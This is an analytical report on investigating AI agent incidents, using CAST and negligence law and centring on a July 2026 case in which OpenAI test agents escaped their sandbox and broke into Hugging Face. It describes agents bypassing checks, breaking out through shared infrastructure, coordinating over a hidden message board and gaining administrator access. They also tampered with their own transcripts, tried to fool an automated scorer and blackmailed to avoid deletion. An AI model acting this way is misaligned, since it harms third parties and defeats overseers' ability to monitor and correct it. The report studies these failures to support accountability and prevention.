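To answer these questions, researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data with AI classifiers to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. In an ablation test, they would retrain the model without part of the training data to see how its behaviour changed. This could provide strong evidence about the origin of the behaviour, but retraining a frontier model is expensive. In August, Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's earlier training incidents or its planned remedies.

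Whether more severe behaviour is likely depends partly on why the agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls an action a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intentions. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. A filter that holds destructive commands for human approval may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that deleted the code deliberately may find a way around the filter.

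The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In another, in 86 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18 per cent when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. That instruction clearly contributed to the blackmail, but didn't explain why it still occurred in 18 per cent of runs without it.

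The post also sketches an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model asked to make a small change to a software library. A check blocked the change because the library already contained many errors. In 13 per cent of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and it sometimes complained in its reasoning about the amount of work. It cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When researchers described the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which suggests that it had not misunderstood the task.

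The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating. They concluded that it had bypassed the check intentionally but found no substantial evidence that it knew its developer would disapprove. They acknowledged that the model might have recognised the review as a test.

These experiments can help an investigator choose a remedy, but a negligence claim does not depend on the agent's motive. A developer can be careless in releasing either a confused agent or a hostile one. The motive matters legally if it helps show what the developer should have foreseen.

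### CAST and the layers of control

CAST, or Causal Analysis based on System Theory, extends the inquiry from the agent to everyone responsible for controlling it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from a theory that treats accidents as failures of control. An analysis has five stages:

1. Define the loss and the hazard behind it, and establish the sequence of events.
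2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. Examine each controller's responsibilities and actions, and why those actions seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect several layers, such as poor communication or pressure to meet a deadline.
5. Recommend changes and make someone responsible for following them up.

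Every controller acts on a model of what it controls, and that model may be wrong. An indicator light led the operators at Three Mile Island to think the relief valve was shut. At Boeing, Michael Teal approved a more powerful MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. In both cases, an investigator using CAST would go on to examine why accurate information did not reach the people who needed it.

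*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record of agents' actions. The paper describes CAST as deliberately blame-free and suggests that the same record could serve both a CAST analysis and a liability investigation.

A related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is used before an accident to find ways that control could fail. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts it into a guide for AI and finds that it can reveal possible sources of harm in both development and operation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to the most capable models. A developer that has done this analysis has already mapped a control structure that investigators can check. If the developer identified a hazard and did nothing, a claimant could use the analysis as evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

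### An invented incident

Suppose a frontier developer is testing whether a new model can break into a company's computers. The target is a simulated company with an invented web address. One Friday evening the simulated server fails to start, and the network sends the agent's requests to a real business that owns the address. The agent guesses a password, copies customer records and corrupts a database of orders. The developer learns of this on Monday, when the business calls. The loss is the damage to the business, and the hazard is an agent with access to computers outside its test environment.

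The agent's instructions were to attack the company at that address. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the records looked genuine but attributed this to a realistic test. Investigators replay the run 200 times against a copy of the server, and the agent continues the attack in 120 of them. When they add an instruction to stop if the target might be real, it continues in only 4, which suggests that the original attack was a mistake. The training records show a deeper cause. Every target in training was fake, however realistic it looked, so the agent had never lost a reward by assuming that a target was simulated.

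An engineer had copied the test environment's network settings from an older, harmless test in which agents could connect to almost any website. An automatic check should have caught this, but it tried to reach only one website, failed, and labelled the environment "isolated". People trusted that label more than they should have, as operators did with the valve light at Three Mile Island.

The monitoring software flagged the agent's traffic within four minutes. The two people on duty had already received 400 alerts that day, nearly all of them false. They saw the environment described as "isolated" and closed the alert. Other staff with the same information would probably have done the same, which under Reason's substitution test suggests that these two were not to blame.

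The managers had brought the model's release forward by two weeks and cancelled a two-day manual review of the network settings. A security engineer had warned in writing that settings from older tests could leave connections open. The head of testing read the warning and postponed the work until after the release. The executives who chose the date received a weekly summary that described testing as on schedule and did not mention the warning.

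The regulator required the developer to publish a safety policy, in which the developer promised to isolate dangerous tests. But the regulator had no inspectors to check whether it did, and developers had to report only incidents that injured someone. Another company had a similar escape in the spring and did not report it because nobody was hurt.

Investigators using CAST would connect these findings. The label misled the monitoring staff, and the new schedule removed the manual review that might have exposed the problem. The investigators could recommend that the developer test isolation by trying many outside connections, stop a run if its target fails to start, and let someone outside the release team delay a test. They could also ask the regulator to collect reports of near misses.

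If the business sues, the same findings matter in a different way. We assume here that the court accepts that the developer owed the business a duty of care and that the corrupted database counts as damage.

| Finding | Does it bear on the developer's negligence? |
|---|---|
| The agent mistook a real server for a simulated one | Not by itself, because an agent cannot be negligent. It matters if the developer had seen similar mistakes. |
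| Every realistic target in training was fake | Only if a careful developer would have anticipated the effect. |
| The engineer reused unsafe settings | Yes. If this was careless, the employer usually has to answer for it. |
| The automatic check tried one website | Yes, if a reasonable developer would have tested more connections. |
| The monitoring staff closed the alert | Weakly as to their own conduct, but more strongly as to the company's staffing and alert system. |
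| The head of testing postponed the repair after a written warning | Yes. The company knew of the risk and had time to act, which might even support a finding of recklessness. |
| The executives did not hear about the warning | Yes, as evidence of poor organisation. Their ignorance would not erase what the head of testing knew. |
| The regulator had no inspectors and a narrow reporting rule | No. This is a reason to change the rules, and does not excuse the developer. |
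| Another company had a similar escape | Only if the developer knew, or should have known, about it. |

The business would still have to prove causation. If the reviewer would have tried the outside connections, the cancelled review would probably have prevented the attack. If the reviewer would only have read the "isolated" label, cancelling the review made no difference, and the business would need to rely on another breach.

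The CAST report could become evidence in the lawsuit. The federal rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits would not cover a developer's own analysis, although the developer's lawyers might argue that the report was privileged. The risk of disclosure gives the developer a reason to write less down, but CAST depends on people explaining candidly why a bad decision seemed sensible.

### Gaps in the system and evidence of prevention

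Many incidents may never reach this kind of analysis. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. More sensitive monitors might catch more incidents but would produce more false alarms. When several agents work together, their stored memories may not show which agent caused what. Fuller records of users' conversations would help, but they create a privacy risk, and attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymised data.

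There is also no agreement on whether an incident report should contain enough detail to establish causes or simply flag events that deserve investigation. Under the European Commission's draft template, the first report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the root cause. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wants detailed causal categories from the start. The Commission's approach seems more realistic for agents because testing an explanation can take a long time, but early reports will be of little use unless someone follows them up.

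Sidhu and colleagues find similar disagreement over how to count and classify incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. There is also no rule for whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, which makes it hard to tell whether an investigation has reduced recurrence.

Sidhu and colleagues also caution that collecting information does not reduce risk by itself. In the shutdown and blackmail experiments, changing the suspected cause reduced the behaviour, which is some evidence that finding a cause can help, but only for particular models in particular situations. A clearer instruction might fail with a new model, or in a task where nobody thought to include it. Ezell and colleagues published their framework in 2025 and METR its questions in 2026, so there has been little time to see whether either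 helps prevent incidents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice claims and turned them into best practices for anaesthesia, and credits the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply. The project's contribution is hard to isolate because anaesthetists also adopted better monitoring equipment in the same period. The example supports studying many cases together and acting on the results, but it does not show that CAST or fault trees work better than other methods.

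Lessons about AI may also go out of date faster. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers, report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. With enough reports, insurers could compare later losses at companies that fixed the causes with losses at companies that did not.

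## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: events and causes

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's servers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must attack a target program and bring back a piece of hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to attack only those targets, on computers without internet access.

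About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that Wijk and colleagues published theirs.

### Two months of warnings

Agents at OpenAI obtained software packages from Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could connect to the internet, although many of the agents could not. Many agents shared one login for it, so they could find files that other agents had left there.

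The first such file dates from 20 April, but agents began communicating in May, during training, when some of them received tasks they could not complete as intended. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. It tried to break out through Artifactory, failed, and happened to save a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file missing from its own task. More agents found the notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May agents were using it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

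OpenAI began training the research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The message board was still in use, so agents running on the new model could learn from earlier agents' posts.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

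The activity continued until 4 July, when it overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Responders then discovered the administrator access. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the system, which also erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It later wrote that the message board and its significance had not been apparent to the leaders handling the response.

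### From the restart to the disclosure

The main events after the restart were as follows, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed begin at about 21:00. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet at 00:06. By the evening they have a new message board. |
| 9 July | Agents take over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and later use it as a base. |
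| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11 July | At 04:38 agents obtain secret credentials from a Hugging Face server. At 16:07 they run their own commands on one. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers. |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
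| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to replace the logins and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

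OpenAI had therefore missed the attack as it happened, and for a week afterwards did not know that its own agents were responsible. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* argues that the public particularly needs to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the agents and before OpenAI noticed them. OpenAI says the agents turned back to its own networks.

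The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43 agents had begun reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took control of the machine Artifactory ran on, and they later gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In a separate run that day, agents on a third, unreleased model regained administrator access to Artifactory with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says these events did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack and did not affect its customers' data.

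### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Some agents coordinated the others and assigned them work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

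The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The damage was limited given the access they had obtained, which included credentials for databases and the company's messaging platform.

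Many of the agents went looking for information about an automated scorer, hoping to learn how to fool it. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that such a scorer would check how they had obtained each task's flag. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but within hours of setting up the message board, many of them had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task.

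Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified 97 that sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 that sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 per cent and solutions for roughly 30 per cent. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and the two motives often overlapped, so the evidence that both were present is stronger than the evidence for which was more common. However, the agents' reasoning was much better evidence of motive than Hugging Face's server records. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

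The attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had generated.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". These examples make it unlikely that the attack happened because agents simply misunderstood the task.

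### What training had rewarded

In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another task, an agent needed to change the time shown on a social media post but had no button for doing so. It gave itself full control of its computer and changed the time. It was rewarded too, and each reward made similar behaviour more likely.

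OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings in forbidden ways. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents had generalised from legitimate training in teamwork.

This is good evidence that training contributed, although it comes entirely from OpenAI. It does not show how much each reward mattered, because the model was learning persistence and collaboration at the same time. An ablation test could help separate these influences, but OpenAI reported none. The cause was probably not limited to one prototype, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack.

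### Tasks that could not be solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

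(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. The proportion that models never solved may be lower because models can sometimes get the flag another way.

The difference is large enough to be convincing evidence that unsolvable tasks contributed, and the agents in May had also been stuck. But an unsolvable task was not enough by itself to make an agent join the message board. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly among tens of thousands of agents, several thousand must have received one of the 198, but only about 1,200 joined. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join. They rarely gave up, and turned to riskier methods as they ran out of legitimate ones.

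### Shared software and lowered safeguards

Artifactory's role in the incident is the easiest to establish, because records show that the agents sent messages and reached the internet through it. In May the agents communicated using the login that OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to break in. After the outage, OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared login, but agents could still leave messages without it.

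Communication between agents made the attack much more serious. An agent that found a login or a weakness could pass it to hundreds of others, and Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents probably could not have reached alone. But communication was probably not the original source of the misconduct, because on 13 May a single agent had already used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file.

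OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking. This was partly unavoidable, because a classifier that blocks hacking would block the test. The agents had neither the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial agents nor an automatic reviewer to check risky actions before they happened. OpenAI could have used both of these protections without preventing the test.

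After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model taking ExploitGym attacked computers outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the layers, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But the results were preliminary, and the experiment did not recreate a message board with hundreds of agents urging each other on, so the same instructions and software might have reduced attacks less in July.

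### Monitoring and the decisions after each warning

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the result does not show how well the version available in early July would have worked.

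Poor monitoring cannot explain everything either, because several warnings reached OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. A team saw the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June staff identified both the message board and the test behind it, but let the run continue. Eight days later, the leaders responding to the outage apparently lacked this information.

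Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents later found a different way out. Keeping all the tests off until staff understood the earlier escapes would have prevented it, at least during the pause. The decision to restart on 7 July was therefore the last clear chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but says it is still reviewing how staff handled them.

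### Did the models outrun the controls?

One reading of the incident is that the models had become too capable for the controls their developer knew how to build. The agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's maker knew about. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the June break-in, but agents reached the internet again about three hours after the earliest July transcripts begin. They then broke into Hugging Face, whose defences OpenAI had no part in designing. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon.

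Cotra calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle" because in six months, agents with the same motives will be better at finding holes in them. She argues that developers also have to stop models from wanting to cheat, under rules that apply to everyone.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the non-profit Abundance Institute, told the House Oversight Committee on 2 December 2026 that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). He said that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs, and that the law could require them to do so with reasonable care. Chilson wanted Congress to rely on existing laws. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat on the committee, favours a tougher approach, but he also said that developers cannot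 call their models too strong to control if they leave gaps in their own systems. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI also chose to build a model with these abilities and to test it without the usual safeguards.

Four facts would help to decide between the readings:

- **Whether an existing control would have worked.** On 20 July OpenAI denied all outside connections to the affected research systems and soon removed Artifactory from them. If ExploitGym could have run under those conditions two weeks earlier, OpenAI had a known way to contain it. If agents later escape from the stricter environments too, the first reading will look stronger.
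- **What the people who approved the restart knew.** Staff had identified the message board on 27 June. Messages and incident records from the following ten days could establish who received that information and whether anyone proposed a longer pause.
- **Why the monitors were off.** A deliberate choice to save money or time would support Chilson. So would an oversight, though it would suggest a different kind of failure. A technical obstacle that OpenAI could not yet overcome would support the first reading.
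- **What OpenAI had noticed in training.** It documented the rise in cheating by reviewing old records after the attack. Earlier warnings from researchers would make the agents' behaviour much less surprising.

The published evidence favours Chilson's reading of this incident. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and messages from other agents. But both had already appeared in May, and by the end of June agents had escaped to the internet and taken over Artifactory. OpenAI therefore knew that another escape was possible, even though the individual flaws were new to it. Separate layers of defence are a long-established protection against undiscovered flaws.

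The first reading is more persuasive as a warning about the future because it explains why fixing one flaw helped so little and why a careful developer could still lose control of a more capable model.

### What OpenAI says it changed

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Some of that work had resumed by late August, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

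The other changes match the causes fairly closely. In its August publications, OpenAI distinguished measures already in force from those it was still developing.

| Cause | In force by late August | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for cheating and unsolvable tasks | A block on ExploitGym | More rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
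| Shared infrastructure | No Artifactory in the affected research systems; no internet access for high-risk work | Further isolation; continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models to find weaknesses |
| Lowered safeguards | Separate approval before each kind of work resumes, with limits on networks and prompts | Wider tests for misconduct in models used only inside the company |
| Absent monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Automatic shutdown when staff do not respond |
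| Slow response to warnings | A duty to pause after the most severe alerts unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Clearer rules on who must respond, and who may stop a run or restart it |

The restrictions on network access are the easiest to verify, because a tester can try to get around them. Changes to training are harder to judge, because an agent may learn to stop when a task is obviously broken but still cheat when a solution seems possible. So far, only OpenAI has provided evidence that the remedies work.

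The 30-minute rule addresses the most avoidable failure, since on-call staff in June confirmed that the activity was real but let it continue. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI's planned response system is supposed to cover both kinds of warning.

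## How outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Most of the public evidence about the agents' motives comes from their investigation, which is a good test of what outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates voluntarily but decides what they may examine.

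### The terms

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July 2026, eight days after the company disclosed its part in the attack. They planned one two-day visit to OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI later invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. The agreement covered seven questions. Wijk and colleagues explain that six of them closely resemble questions METR had published the day before. These six concern the models involved, their instructions, and the agents' actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration.

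OpenAI requested the seventh question, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question suited the company because it drew attention to the test and away from OpenAI's controls, but the evidence about unsolvable tasks shows that it was also fair.

The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to run OpenAI's models on the evidence. They could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not replay the attack under different conditions.

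OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also sent four rounds of feedback on drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

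The investigators marked important redactions, but OpenAI still had more control over their report than parties to an NTSB investigation have over the Board's, because those parties cannot delete passages.

### What a negligence case would still need

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the training runs in May, when agents began leaving each other messages, and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreement also excluded several subjects regardless of date, nearly all of which would matter in a negligence case.

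| Excluded subject | How it bears on negligence |
|---|---|
| The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards | Breach: did OpenAI omit precautions that a reasonable developer would have taken? |
| Whether the attack was part of a wider pattern | Foreseeability: had OpenAI already seen its agents do similar things? |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Causation and foreseeability: did OpenAI reward the behaviour, and could it have noticed? |
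| The extent of the security breach | Damage: what did the attack cost Hugging Face and others? |
| OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies | Breach: what had staff known and decided, and were better controls available? |

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how the datasets were built. None of the seven questions concerned the staff who let the test continue in June or the people who approved the restart on 7 July. By comparison, the commission on Three Mile Island examined managers and the regulator as well as operators.

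OpenAI's own report covers some of the excluded subjects. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages; the outside researchers' report is 91. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to check its claims, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether the company was careless.

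Even a safety investigation would need to cover some of these subjects, because the search for a root cause usually leads to the organisation. If Uber had set similar terms for the investigation of the Tempe crash, the NTSB could have reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash but could not have examined why Uber removed the second operator.

### The records and the model that read them

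One of the investigators' two main sources was a copy of the agents' main message board that OpenAI made on 20 July. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had broken up to post. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items that the investigators did not fully classify.

The other source was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one transcript and about 130,000 hours to read them all.

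The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They had it search the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. The model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An agent running on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions. The three investigators checked what they could by hand.

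In one search, researchers looked for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. They found three to six that had considered it and none that had done it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Developers could help prevent similar incidents by giving agents a reporting channel and training them to use it.

The model's output came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

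### How each visit changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more when they asked for broader data. The investigators received the full copy of the message board late on the last day. In their draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the transcripts were.

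The outside researchers asked for a wider set on 3 August but offered to continue with what they had if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything.

During their second visit, the outside researchers tested the transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The early drafts had therefore relied on partial evidence selected by the company under investigation. OpenAI says it picked transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion, and nothing suggests that it chose them to mislead. But selecting transcripts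 this way can overrepresent the agents that broke in and underrepresent those that planned or supported the attack.

OpenAI then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. On the third visit, the investigators could work out which agents had written and read particular messages. A recurring name on the board turned out to belong to an agent that was assigning work to many of the others. The investigators had thought the name referred to a phase of a project.

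On the second-to-last day, the researchers also discovered that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). An earlier search for deception had missed the tampering. Cotra had at first mistakenly expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted the test's answers.

An investigation limited to the original two days would have missed the tampering and much of the agents' organisation. The investigators deserve credit for testing the data they received instead of assuming it was complete, and OpenAI deserves some for responding when the test revealed problems. But the second and third visits depended entirely on OpenAI's willingness to invite the investigators back.

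### Missing evidence

The investigators repeated their completeness test on the final set of transcripts. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, identified a likely author for six more, and found nothing for the last one. They estimated that agents in the set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90 per cent of it. Some transcripts stopped early, and others had gaps because an agent's computer had reset.

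A sample of 100 is small, so the figure of 93 could easily be five points too high or too low. The test also started from messages on the main board, so it could not count agents that communicated only in other places. The investigators found agents exchanging information elsewhere, but judged this to be a small minority of the relevant communication.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. The gaps appear to be mostly technical and are unlikely to overturn the main findings about hundreds of agents. They matter more for rare events, because if only two or three agents had done something much worse, the evidence could be in the missing logs.

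Other evidence was lost before the investigators arrived. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left there in previous weeks. Rebuilding was a reasonable way to remove whatever the agents had planted, but if OpenAI had made a copy first, it would have preserved evidence of what they were doing in June. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. For the period between that transcript and 7 July, they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

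### An unreliable analyst

GPT-5.6 Sol made some serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

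The model's bias was harder to correct. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as routine diagnostics. The model's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

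The investigators also had to consider whether the model might lie to them. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading about cooperation between agents might have made the model more inclined to protect them. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

Another problem is that the analyst was a model made by the company under investigation. Such a model could describe its developer's conduct too kindly even if nobody intended it to, although the risk was smaller here because the seven questions were mainly about agents. One check would be to give a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model and compare the results. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI's terms had allowed this, which the report does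 not settle. OpenAI might reasonably object to sending its agents' reasoning to a competitor, but the investigators could have run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers.

Kahn argues that these errors also cast doubt on OpenAI's plan to have models monitor other models' chains of thought. The criticism has some merit, especially if the monitor is biased in favour of the agent it is watching. But monitoring is easier than investigating. A monitor only has to detect that an agent is breaking into another company, while Wijk and colleagues were trying to reconstruct what 1,200 agents had planned together over several days.

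### Falsified records

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small, easily recognised tests. The agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. A separate search found no evidence that the agents had manipulated their chains of thought for this purpose, which supports the report's findings about motive.

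The known cases therefore probably change the account of the attack very little. But 7 per cent is likely to be an underestimate, because the search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. More skilful tampering would also be harder to find. The investigators doubted that it had occurred mainly because they saw no cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

Agents could probably have edited or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator control of the cluster that ran Artifactory a day earlier. The investigators found no successful attempt to do this in the transcripts they had, and the agents had little reason to try, but the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July.

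Investigators of earlier accidents rarely had to worry that the machine had altered its own records. People did falsify some of the evidence at Davis-Besse, and the plant's videotapes exposed them. An AI investigation likewise needs at least one set of records that the agents cannot reach. Hugging Face's logs provided a partial check on the transcripts. For example, both show that the agents lost access on 13 July. No outside record could confirm the agents' reasoning, because only OpenAI had stored it.

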